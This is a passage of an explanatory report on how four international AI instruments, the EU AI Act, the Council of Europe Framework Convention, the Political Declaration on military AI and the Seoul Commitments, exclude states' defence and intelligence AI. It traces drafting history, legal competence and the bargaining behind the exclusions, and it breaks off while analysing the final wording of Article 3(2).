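# National-security exclusions in international AI agreements and commitments

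## Four instruments and how each treats states' own AI

A national-security exclusion is a provision or design choice that leaves a state's defence, military or intelligence AI outside the duties of an international instrument. The four main attempts so far to set international rules for AI, all from 2023 and 2024, have such exclusions. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a pledge by governments, led by the United States. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a pledge by companies, made at a summit in Seoul. The AI Act is a European Union (EU) law, and the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a Council of Europe treaty meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. None of the four places a binding, checkable duty on the AI that states build or use for defence and intelligence.

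The two legal texts cover much of governments' use of AI, and either can apply to a tax office, a police force or a public hospital. They exclude the AI of the armed forces and, with more qualification in the treaty than in the Act, that of the intelligence services. The boundary is hard to draw because AI is dual use, meaning that the same technology serves civilian and military purposes. A program that sorts a hospital's records, for example, can also sort intercepted messages.

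### Who wrote the instruments and whom they bind

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, best known for the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. It is separate from the EU. As SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* explains, its membership overlaps with the EU's 27 states but also includes the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Albania, Norway and Georgia. In 2019 the Council of Europe asked a committee to study whether an AI treaty was feasible, and a successor committee drafted and negotiated the text from 2022. All 46 members took part, as did the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, academia and industry attended as observers. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

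Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that this negotiating setting affected the treaty's scope, including how it deals with public authorities and private actors. Article 3 obliges each party to apply the convention to AI activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf (Council of Europe, 2024). For other private actors, a party may either apply the treaty's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles directly, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

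The Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report to the treaty defines "public authority" broadly, as any public-law body at any level, from supranational to municipal, and any private person who exercises official powers. Contracts and procurement are also covered, so a ministry cannot avoid the treaty by hiring a firm to run its system. The duties are fairly concrete for a human-rights treaty. Parties must ensure that people affected by an AI system get enough information to challenge a decision, can complain to a competent authority, and know when they are dealing with a machine. Parties must also assess the risks to human rights and democracy repeatedly over a system's life. The report gives welfare benefits, asylum procedures and policing as examples of where harm could arise, all of which are mainly state functions.

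The AI Act is an EU regulation, not a treaty. The European Parliament and the Council (where the national governments sit) adopted it together, and it applies directly in all 27 member states without ratification. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). It governs the sale, supply and use of AI systems in the EU, and it treats government bodies much like companies. The definition of a "provider" in SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope* (2024), an annotated copy of the Act's provision on scope, includes a public authority or agency that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, so an agency that builds a system purely for its own use is also a provider.

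The AI Act is domestic law rather than a treaty, but it is included here partly because it sets common rules for 27 states with their own armies and intelligence services, which had to agree on whether those rules would cover those services. The EU also uses the Act to implement the Framework Convention. An EU text on joining the treaty, reproduced by EU Monitor, provides that implementation within the Union will be exclusively through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. An exclusion in the Act therefore largely carries over into how the EU applies the treaty.

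The other two instruments are promises. The Political Declaration is the only one of the four that governments wrote specifically for military AI. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, includes the November 2023 text as *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023). The text lists measures that endorsing states "should" take, such as legal reviews, testing and oversight by senior officials. A state joins by endorsing the declaration. No parliament ratifies it, and no court or inspectorate enforces it.

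The Seoul Commitments came out of the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted in May 2024. The two governments announced them, but the signatories were companies. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) names the original sixteen, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai. The companies promised to manage severe risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and to publish a framework showing how. The text mentions governments mainly as bodies that companies consult or inform.

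### Defence, security and the forms an exclusion can take

These texts repeatedly use the terms "national defence" and "national security". National defence is narrower and covers the armed forces and their tasks, including, for example, an air force's target-recognition software. National security also covers intelligence, counter-intelligence and, on some readings, counter-terrorism. It therefore includes a domestic intelligence service's tool for sifting intercepted calls, even though the armed forces don't use it.

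According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the treaty covers regular law enforcement, even when it deals with threats to public security, so long as the state's national security interests are not at stake. The same face-recognition system might therefore be covered when detectives use it to find a burglar but not when they use it to find a suspected bomber. The AI Act raises the same difficulty. A commentary on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, suggests that the difficulty of distinguishing national from public security might limit the effect of the Act's exception, and warns of legal uncertainty in an already complex field.

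Drafters have several ways of keeping security AI out, and what remains of the duty depends on which they choose.

The most complete exclusion is a scope exclusion, under which the instrument does not apply to an activity at all. Article 3(4) of the Framework Convention is an example: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The AI Act has a broader scope exclusion. Under Article 2(3), as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, the Act does not apply to AI systems in so far as they are marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity involved. The exclusion therefore covers a contractor that builds such a system for an army as well as the army itself.

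An opt-out clause is weaker, because it lets a state apply the instrument to an activity without requiring it to. Article 3(2) of the Framework Convention gives each party this choice for AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that such activities respect international law, including human-rights obligations, and the state's own democratic institutions. A party could thus choose to run its intelligence service by the treaty's rules, whereas its army's AI is outside the treaty even if the government wants it covered. In practice the distinction already looks slight. The EU text in EU Monitor describes national-security activities as "excluded from the scope of the Convention", and the explanatory report also calls the clause an "exception from the scope". Because Article 34 allows no reservation (a unilateral statement by which a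 state exempts itself from part of a treaty) except one for federal states, a government that wanted its security services left out had to get that into the text.

A limitation clause, by contrast, keeps the activity covered but allows the state to restrict particular duties where this is necessary and proportionate. Human-rights treaties commonly handle security this way. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, a government may interfere with private life for the sake of national security only if the law provides for the interference and it is necessary in a democratic society. An intelligence service under such a clause has to justify each restriction, in court if necessary. None of the four AI instruments uses this form for defence or intelligence AI. The explanatory report mentions the same tests of legality, necessity and proportionality, but as requirements of other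 treaties.

A self-judging clause lets a state decide for itself whether its security interests justify an exception. The standard example is in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention has no such words, so in principle a government can be wrong about whether an activity relates to national security. But the treaty provides very few ways to challenge such a claim, so a state can still come close to judging its own case. Article 29 leaves disputes between parties to negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The oversight bodies that Article 26 requires are national ones. Article 24 requires each party to report on what it has done about public authorities and private actors under Article 3(1), but not on activities it has withheld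 under Article 3(2).

Two further forms of exclusion involve no explicit clause. The first is a signatory list without states, as in the Seoul Commitments. A defence ministry or state laboratory that trained its own frontier model would have no obligations under the commitments because it never made them. For a company that did make them, they still apply when its customer is an army, since the text has no exception for military uses. The second is a voluntary pledge that covers the activity but cannot be legally enforced, such as the Political Declaration. Its measures concern "military AI capabilities" and "military organizations", so a civilian intelligence agency appears to fall outside it.

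Article 3(3) of the Framework Convention also affects security AI, without mentioning it. It excludes from the treaty research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exclusion applies to both civilian and government laboratories.

| Instrument | Legal force | Who is bound | States' civilian AI | States' defence and intelligence AI |
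|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention (2024) | Treaty; binding on parties once in force | States that ratify, and the EU | Inside: public authorities and private actors working for them | Defence: outside altogether. National security: each party may leave it out, subject to the consistency condition |
| EU AI Act (2024) | EU regulation; directly applicable law | Providers and users of AI in the 27 EU states, public bodies included | Inside: the Act applies to public authorities as well as companies | Outside, where the purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security |
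| Political Declaration (2023) | None; political pledge | Endorsing states, by their word only | Not addressed | Military AI: inside, by voluntary pledge. Civilian intelligence agencies: not mentioned |
| Seoul Commitments (2024) | None; voluntary pledge | Companies, sixteen at the launch | No duty on states | No duty on states; signatory companies' promises have no military exception |

### Where the instruments stand in late 2026

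Of the four instruments, only the AI Act is law in force, with enforceable duties for public authorities in Europe today. The EU amended it in 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

The Framework Convention has gained signatures faster than ratifications, and a signature alone does not make a state a party. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories: 15 Council of Europe members, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine; five non-member states, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay; and the EU. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed in its own name. Albania signed most recently, on 15 June 2026, and the Council of Europe (2026) announced its signature as the twenty-first.

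Only one of the 21, the EU, has ratified. It did so on 15 May 2026, at a meeting of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Article 30 requires five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states.

Even then, the treaty would enter into force only on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so four ratifications in the last days of October 2026 would have brought it into force on 1 February 2027 at the earliest. As of December 2026 it binds no one, so its duties on public authorities do not yet apply, and no government has had occasion to invoke the national-security opt-out in Article 3(2). Without any practice to go on, it is unclear how broadly parties will read the opt-out.

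The two pledges have no such threshold, and neither contains a procedure for becoming law. The Political Declaration asks endorsing states to make their commitment public and to release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, but lets them choose what to release. The Seoul Commitments set one firm date, the February 2025 AI summit in France, by which each company was to publish its safety framework.

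### Four explanations

None of the four instruments sets binding rules for states' own national-security AI, and there are competing explanations. The legal explanation is that the organisations behind the two legal texts had no power to make rules on defence. A political explanation is that some governments made the exclusion a condition of joining the treaty, and the others accepted it to reach agreement. A strategic explanation is that no state will bind its own military AI while its rivals stay free to build theirs. Finally, the omission may owe less to security than to the fact that companies were building the most capable models, and so were the ones to bind.

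## First explanation: the organisations had no power over defence

An international organisation can make rules only on subjects its member states have assigned to it. According to the legal explanation, the exclusions in the AI Act and the Framework Convention follow from that principle. The states that founded the EU and the Council of Europe kept control of defence, and the EU's founders also kept control of national security. The drafters who excluded armies and intelligence services were therefore recording a limit that already existed.

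### The limits in the founding treaties

The competence of an organisation such as the EU is its legal power to make rules on a subject. Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), the EU has only the competences that its member states confer on it, and the rest stay with the states. Article 4(2) also requires the EU to respect the essential functions of the state, including territorial integrity, law and order and national security. Under the same article, national security in particular "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State".

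The AI Act's legal basis is consistent with this explanation. The Commission proposed the Act under two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Article 114 lets the EU harmonise national laws so that the internal market works, and Article 16 lets it protect personal data. Neither is an obvious basis for regulating how an air force tests its target-recognition software. The EU does have a common defence policy, but that policy has separate rules in the Treaty on European Union (TEU), under which governments decide mostly by unanimity and cannot adopt legislation.

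Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, points out in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that two earlier EU laws, the General Data Protection Regulation and the directive on police data, also exclude national-security activities. On this view, the AI Act's exclusion is a standard term of EU law that has little to do with AI. Constantino and van der Linden suggest in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* (2025) that the Commission also wanted to avoid legal challenges from member states arguing that the EU lacked competence. Any member state can ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul a law on that ground, so even a doubtful limit on the EU's powers might have been enough to keep intelligence services out of the Act.

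The Council of Europe's limit is older and plainer. Ten states signed its Statute in London in May 1949, a month after the North Atlantic Treaty had created a separate alliance for defence. Article 1(d) of the Statute puts national defence outside the organisation's scope. Article 3(4) of the Framework Convention repeats the Statute's sentence, replacing only "the Council of Europe" with "this Convention", and the European Commission describes the exclusion as in line with the Statute. The legal explanation works best here, because the rule is 75 years older than the Convention and no government had to ask for it.

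But the Statute does not mention national security, and the Council of Europe has made rules on it since its earliest years. The European Convention on Human Rights applies to intelligence services, which is why Vogiatzoglou finds the security clause in the AI treaty "particularly challenging to justify". The organisation has also made rules that cover defence. Its modernised data-protection convention, opened for signature in 2018, applies to the processing of personal data for national-security and defence purposes and handles both with a limitation clause. The Statute can therefore explain Article 3(4) of the Framework Convention but not the national-security opt-out in Article 3(2). Even for Article 3(4), a narrower clause may have been possible. The EU faced a separate limit in the treaty talks because the Commission had no mandate to negotiate on national security.

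### Article 2(3) of the AI Act, part by part

The AI Act's exclusion is longer than the treaty's and has three subparagraphs. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces them in full in its online guide, the *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*.

Under the opening subparagraph, the Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law, and in any event it does not "affect the competences of the Member States concerning national security". This applies to any type of entity a state entrusts with the task, including a private firm that runs an interception system for an intelligence service. Read alone, the clause changes little, because a regulation could not take away a competence that the treaties reserve to the states. How much it protects depends on how the Court of Justice interprets Article 4(2). The clause mentions national security but not defence.

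The middle subparagraph contains the main exclusion, which applies to a system only "where and in so far" as its purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security. The same image-recognition tool is therefore excluded from the Act when an air force uses it to find tanks, but covered when a customs office uses it to check lorries. The phrase "with or without modification" extends the exclusion to commercial products that an army buys off the shelf. It is harder to determine how "exclusively" applies to a general-purpose model with both military and civilian customers.

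As in the opening clause, the type of entity makes no difference. *Automating Authority*, a 2025 study by the civil-liberties organisation Statewatch, concludes that a police force using an AI system for national-security purposes would be outside the Act. By the same logic, a defence ministry is not automatically exempt. If it used AI to decide on housing benefits for the families of former soldiers, it would struggle to show that the purpose was exclusively military.

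The last subparagraph exempts AI systems that are not sold in the EU but whose output is used there exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Without this exemption, the Act could cover such systems, because Article 2(1) extends it to providers and users outside the EU when the output of their systems is used inside it. For example, the Act could apply to an American contractor that analyses satellite images on servers in Virginia and sends the results to a European army, even if the contractor sold no systems in Europe.

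Recital 24, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles, covers systems that change purpose. If an army lends a drone with person-detection software for a flood rescue, the software comes under the Act, even if this use is temporary, and the body using it for the rescue must make sure that it complies. A provider that markets a system for both excluded and civilian purposes must also comply, but an army that buys the system may still use it for military purposes without following the Act. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not create duties by themselves, so a court would have to find these rules in the words of Article 2(3).

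### Two sets of reasons in Recital 24

The same recital gives different reasons for excluding defence and national security. For defence, it cites Article 4(2) TEU and the special features of national and common EU defence policy. Those policies are subject to public international law, which the recital calls "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities. For national security, it cites the states' sole responsibility under Article 4(2), the operational needs of security work, and the national rules that already apply to that work.

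Each pair contains one reason about power and one about suitability. If the Union had no power over these subjects, it would not matter whether international or national law suited them better. The reasons about suitability suggest that the drafters also thought the exclusion was good policy, or that they did not want to rest it on Article 4(2) alone. Constantino and van der Linden give an example that supports the policy argument. The Dutch law on the intelligence services already requires accurate data, trustworthy algorithms and human involvement, much as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, so applying the Act to those services might add little. They doubt that the argument works for states whose services have a worse record.

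The reasons also changed during the negotiations. The Commission's draft recital of 2021 excluded military AI where its use fell exclusively under the Union's common foreign and security policy. By mid-2022, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) instead justified excluding defence by the special features of defence policy and by international law. It cited Article 4(2) only for national security, whereas the final recital cites it for both. Drafters often improve their legal reasoning, so the change does not show that the earlier reasons were insincere. But the exclusion of military AI stayed in place while its justification changed, and the argument from competence under Article 4(2) came last.

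That argument has a further problem in the case of defence, because the EU has used its market powers on military goods before. Two directives of 2009 regulate defence procurement and the transfer of defence products between member states. Article 346 TFEU lets a state take measures it considers necessary for its essential security interests in the arms trade, which would be pointless if that trade were wholly outside EU law. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes the sale of military AI as well as its use. The Union's lack of power over how armies fight is a good explanation for excluding use, but a much weaker one for excluding sale.

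### How the exclusion grew

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had one short exclusion, for "AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes". ECNL (2022), a legal centre for civil-society organisations, compared it with the first compromise text from the national governments in the Council of the EU. Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, had extended the exclusion to "military or national security purposes".

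In a November 2021 progress report, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, the Council of the EU's Slovenian presidency described the addition as a clarification required by the treaties, citing "Article 4(2) of TFEU" (a misprint for the TEU). The word "clarification" fits the legal explanation. If Article 4(2) protects national security anyway, the Commission may have seen no need to repeat it, and leaving it out in April 2021 would not mean that the Commission wanted to regulate intelligence services. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws partly on interviews, describes a more contested process, in which the omission set off a debate and member states insisted that all security, intelligence and defence applications stay outside the Act, in line with Article 4(2).

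By the summer of 2022, under the Czech presidency, the text also named defence. Mangin's *Artificial intelligence, Czech Presidency of EU Council* reports that most governments welcomed the exclusion of national security, though several wanted its scope clarified. Ministers unanimously adopted the Council's negotiating position on 6 December 2022.

The official papers do not show which governments pushed for this. Eighteen member states sent written comments before the Slovenian draft, but the progress report names none of them. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributes the exemptions to the will of "a number of Member States". The names come from *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), for which the reporting network Investigate Europe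 analysed more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. According to the minutes for 18 November 2022, the French representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Eight governments backed France at a later meeting: Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden.

This is good evidence that France led the defence of the clause, with eight named allies, but it doesn't show that France first proposed it, because national security had already been in the text for a year when France sought to maintain it. The journalists also describe the clause loosely. They imply that an earlier version let only the military carry out surveillance in public spaces, but the Commission's version simply left military systems out of the law. It remains unclear which state first asked for the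 addition in 2021.

The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, without the Council's exemption for national security. Parliament and the Council then negotiated with the Commission in meetings called trilogues. That October, the Spanish presidency set out two possible compromises in a note for the ambassadors, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). One was a sentence closer to the Treaty, under which the Act would be "without prejudice to the competences and responsibility of the Member States" for defence and national security, in line with EU law. The other kept the Council's exemption for defence but used more flexible words for national security, such as those in the Data Act, an EU law on access to data. The presidency added that the recitals could refer to the relevant case law.

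The note shows that the negotiators saw several wordings as compatible with the Treaty. Article 4(2) may have required some recognition of the states' responsibility, but it did not require a complete exclusion from scope. In the final text, the subparagraph on competences recognises that responsibility in wording close to the Data Act's, and the subparagraph on purposes keeps the exclusion that the Council wanted. Recital 24 does not mention the case law.

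An official told Maggiore and colleagues that the last trilogue began on 6 December 2023 and lasted a day and a half, and that the negotiators reached the Act's prohibitions only at six in the morning, after a night of talks. An anonymous source in Parliament told the journalists about the fight over national security: "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it." That is one participant's memory, but it fits the Act's text, which is closer to the Council's position than either compromise in the October note.

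The EU reopened the Act in 2026 with a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The agreed text, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), revises Article 2's paragraph on products that have their own safety laws, updates a reference to data protection, and allows lighter duties where product law already gives equal protection. It does not change the exclusion in Article 2(3). Parliament approved the package on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments were due to take effect on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Because the package aimed to reduce burdens on business, its leaving the exclusion unchanged is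 weak evidence of how strongly anyone still supports it.

### The Court of Justice and the limits of Article 4(2)

Governments had a reason not to rely on Article 4(2) alone. On 6 October 2020, six months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, the Court of Justice ruled against governments on the question of scope in two cases where they had invoked the article.

*Privacy International* came from the United Kingdom, where EU law still applied during the transition after Brexit. A 1984 law let a minister order telecoms operators to give the intelligence agencies bulk data showing who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they had said. Privacy International, a London charity, challenged the practice. *La Quadrature du Net*, named after a French digital-rights group, concerned French rules that made operators keep such data for a year and let the intelligence services require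 automated analysis of traffic for terrorist threats. The Court joined a similar Belgian case to it.

The governments argued that all this was national security and so outside EU law. They cited Article 4(2) and the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications, which excludes activities concerning state security. The Court held that an order requiring a telecoms operator to store data or pass it to an agency falls under the directive, because the directive governs how operators process data, and storing data or passing it on is processing, whatever the agency wants it for. Article 4(2) does not change this. States may define their own security interests and choose how to protect them, but EU law does not cease to apply merely because a measure serves national security. The directive is inapplicable only where a state acts directly, without imposing duties on operators.

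Some surveillance could continue even though it came under EU law. The Court rejected the British practice of indiscriminate bulk transfer. But it allowed a state to order general data retention for a limited time when it faces a serious threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable, provided that a court or independent body can review the order. It accepted automated analysis on similar conditions. In effect, the Court treated national security as a ground for restricting particular rights under supervision, as a limitation clause does.

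Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) of the AI Act departs from these rulings. The Court had distinguished between what a state does itself and what it does through private companies, and the Act removes that distinction by excluding security AI "regardless of the type of entity". In her account, the governments were responding to the Court when they sought an almost identical exception in 2021, during negotiations on an electronic communications regulation that never became law, and then obtained it in the AI Act. She adds that the Court has long read security exceptions strictly, and that its case law on the treaties ranks above an ordinary regulation. Maggiore et al. and Statewatch both rely on her for this point, so they add no independent support. Constantino and van der Linden make a separate, narrower claim, reading paragraph 99 of *La Quadrature du Net* to mean that the TEU did not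 require the AI Act to exempt national security or defence.

There is a strong case that Article 2(3) does not conflict with the rulings. The Court held that a government could not invoke Article 4(2) to escape a directive that already covered telecoms operators. It did not hold that every EU law must cover private companies working on national security. The legislature may decide the scope of a new law, and it stated the exclusion expressly in the AI Act. The facts also differ, since the operators in 2020 were compelled to act, whereas a firm that sells software to an army does so by contract.

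This answer seems sound, and it probably protects the exclusion from annulment, but it weakens the legal explanation. If the legislature was free to cover private suppliers of security AI and chose not to, a lack of power cannot explain why they were left out. Only the state's own activity, such as a model that an intelligence service builds and runs without outside help, remains clearly beyond the Union's power. Vogiatzoglou notes that agencies may lack the money and skills to develop such systems without industry, so competence could explain only a fairly small part of the exclusion.

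A future case could still narrow Article 2(3) without striking it down, and Statewatch expects the question to reach the Court. The Court would then have to define national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* it tied the term to activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's basic constitutional, political, economic or social structures. It assigned the general and permanent risk of disturbances, even serious ones, to public security. Under that definition, a government would struggle to exempt cameras it uses against shoplifters or at ordinary demonstrations. Vogiatzoglou doubts that the distinction can work for AI products, because a developer has to know which rules apply before selling a system, when nobody can tell whether it will be used against acute or general threats.

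### What competence predicts, and where it fails

If a lack of power explains the exclusions, they should appear where an organisation lacked power and be absent from instruments whose drafters had it. The evidence fits the first half of this prediction fairly well. The Framework Convention uses the wording of the Council of Europe's Statute to exclude defence, and EU laws on different subjects, such as personal data and industrial data, also exclude national security.

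The second half fails. The governments that endorsed the Political Declaration had full authority over their own armed forces. They wrote about military AI, as the explanation predicts, but they made every measure voluntary, which no rule of competence required. In Seoul, the United Kingdom and South Korea could have added promises about their own ministries and laboratories to those of the companies. The treaty talks raise the same difficulty, because Canada, Japan and the United States are not bound by Article 4(2) TEU. According to Hoxtell, American officials even argued for covering national security.

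States also set these limits. The Statute restricts the Council of Europe and the TEU restricts the EU, but neither prevents the same governments from agreeing binding rules for military AI elsewhere. States have done this for weapons. For example, willing states negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines in talks they set up for the purpose, outside the United Nations' standing disarmament conference.

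## Second explanation: exclusion was the price of agreement

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and each duty it imposes may deter some from joining. According to the political explanation, the negotiators of the Framework Convention gave up coverage of national security to keep reluctant governments from dropping out.

### The case for a bargain

This is a respectable reason for accepting an exclusion. Much of the harm that the treaty aims to prevent could come from welfare offices, police forces and asylum authorities. A treaty that covers these bodies in forty countries probably protects more people than one that also covers intelligence services but has only ten parties. Insisting on covering intelligence services would not have bound those of the reluctant governments, because governments that stayed out would have had no duties under the treaty.

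Hoxtell gives evidence that the negotiators thought in these terms. A key tension was between how precise and demanding the duties would be and how many states would accept them. The European Commission, Germany, France, Spain, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Ireland, Hungary and Romania put broad participation ahead of an ambitious text. They risked little, because the AI Act would bind them whatever the treaty said. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiating committee, argued that rules on AI had to be "binding yet flexible", with room for governments to fit them to their own legal systems. Hoxtell concludes that leaving out national security and most private companies made the treaty attractive to more signatories but probably somewhat less effective.

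Other accounts take a similar view. The trade publication SecurityWeek described the exemptions as the usual ones "necessary to satisfy multiple nations". The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* presents the text as a consensus that the 46 member states reached, with input from influential outsiders, on divisive points including security and defence. But testing this explanation requires knowing which governments demanded the exclusion and which gave way.

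### The talks and the closed drafting group

Only the 46 member states could vote, but Hoxtell's interviewees said that the Commission, which represented the EU, and the United States, an observer, dominated the talks. The United States had influence because the other governments wanted it to sign.

The Commission was not ready to negotiate at the start, since the AI Act was still unfinished. In August 2022 it told EU governments in a letter not to engage further in the talks, according to a report by the news site Euractiv cited in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Most seem to have complied. The Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), dated that September, lists comments from seven member states, of which only Malta and Sweden belong to the EU. The Commission received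 its negotiating mandate in November 2022, and Hoxtell dates the start of serious negotiations to spring 2023.

The United States asked for a drafting group open only to states. Statewatch, again citing Euractiv, reports that the aim was to stop countries' positions from becoming public. It adds that the Council of Europe's secretariat recorded the proposal in the minutes as adopted, although the committee had taken no formal decision. Officials gave Hoxtell more practical reasons, saying that a smaller group would work faster and that leaks had made frank discussion difficult. The Commission at first favoured open drafting but relented when some EU governments sided with the United Kingdom and the United States. Civil-society groups and companies could still speak in the plenary sessions and comment on drafts, usually at short notice, but they were excluded from the meetings where states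 worked out the wording.

Because of this secrecy, the best evidence about the security clause is the committee's successive drafts. They show what changed and when, but not which governments asked for each change.

### The clause in the early drafts

The chair's first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), excluded AI used for national defence but not AI used for national security. Intelligence services would therefore have come under the treaty. Article 8 let a state restrict certain rights of the people affected, such as the right to an explanation or to human review of a decision, but only by law and only where the restriction was "necessary and proportionate in a democratic society" for national security or another listed purpose.

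Article 8 was an ordinary limitation clause. It would have let an intelligence service that used AI to pick out suspicious travellers keep this secret from them, provided that a law allowed the secrecy and that it was necessary. The service would still have had to meet its other duties, such as assessing the system's risks. Article 8 allowed no exceptions to the draft's proposed ban on public authorities using biometrics to identify people, so the draft was stricter on intelligence services than any later version. Japan asked how "national defence" differed from the broader "national security".

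The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from January, kept the exclusion for defence. Its limitation clause now referred to "a legitimate public interest", which would surely include security, instead of listing national security and the other purposes. The first draft's preamble had called for a "proper balance" between human rights and economic, security and other interests, and Sweden had asked whether human rights should come first. The January preamble gave rights somewhat more weight, calling for respect for human rights while taking "due account" of the other interests.

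In July 2023 the chair went further with the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), whose scope article had no exclusion for defence or national security. Instead, the chapter on principles, which included transparency, accountability and privacy, opened with a general rule on exceptions. Parties could make only those exceptions that their domestic law and international obligations already permitted, on grounds that included national security and defence. The draft treated defence as one ground among others for restricting particular duties, although the Council's Statute puts defence outside the organisation's scope.

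All three texts show what the chair and the secretariat thought they could propose, which may be quite different from what governments would accept. The July draft marked its scope article and its rule on exceptions as proposals that the committee had not yet discussed. The broad security clause appeared only after governments had debated these provisions. This supports the political explanation, because coverage of security shrank once states negotiated over it.

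### Four options in December 2023

The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (18 December 2023) came out of the committee's second reading. It contained four alternative clauses on national security, a sign that governments still disagreed about the form of the exception. The table compares them with the clause the states finally adopted.

| Version | What a state may do | Which security interests | Role of international law | Type of clause |
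|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | It "shall not be required to apply" the treaty | "Essential" interests, with foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence named | A condition, introduced by "if"; respect for democratic institutions is also required | Opt-out |
| Option A2 | As in option A, but with these words still in dispute | An "essential" interest, with the reference to intelligence still in dispute | A condition, introduced by "if"; democratic institutions not mentioned | Opt-out |
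| Option B | Take measures "that it determines are necessary" | National security interests, without "essential" | The measures must be consistent with the state's obligations | Partly self-judging |
| Option C | It "may restrict" the application of provisions | "Essential" interests that the activity is necessary to protect | A condition, introduced by "if" | Limitation |
| Final Article 3(2) | It "shall not be required to apply" the treaty | National security interests, without "essential" | An "understanding"; also covers respect for the state's own democratic institutions | Opt-out |

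Option B would have given governments the most freedom, though it was only partly self-judging. The words "that it determines" let the state decide what is necessary, so another party could hardly object that a surveillance programme was unnecessary. That party could still object that the programme broke international law, because the clause did not leave that judgement to the state.

Option C was the closest to the chair's earlier approach. Under "may restrict", the treaty would still have applied to security work, and a state would have had to identify the provisions it was restricting. But option C was looser than the 2022 limitation clause, because it did not mention proportionality and required the activity, rather than the restriction, to be necessary to protect an essential interest. A service could have argued that its surveillance was necessary without explaining why it also had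 to skip a risk assessment.

Options A and A2 let a state exempt a security activity from the entire treaty, but only if the activity respected international law. On a natural reading, the treaty's duties would therefore still have applied to a state's use of AI for unlawful surveillance.

None of the four options excluded national security from the treaty's scope. For defence, the same draft had only one proposal, which said that the treaty "shall not apply". Governments were evidently bargaining over national security but had little left to settle on defence. The Statute explains the defence clause well enough, so the political explanation should be judged by whether it accounts for Article 3(2).

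### What the final words changed

The states settled the clause within about three months. On 20 March 2024 the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, agreed to send the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) to the organisation's Parliamentary Assembly. Article 3(2) of that draft already had its final wording apart from a single "the".

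The final clause keeps the structure of option A but removes or weakens several of its limits. It replaces "if" with "with the understanding that". The "if" made the exception depend on lawful conduct, whereas an understanding records what the parties assume about each other's conduct. A government accused of unlawful surveillance could argue that it still has the right not to apply the treaty, even if that assumption proves false. The phrase may still have some legal force, but it is a weaker basis for claiming that the treaty applies.

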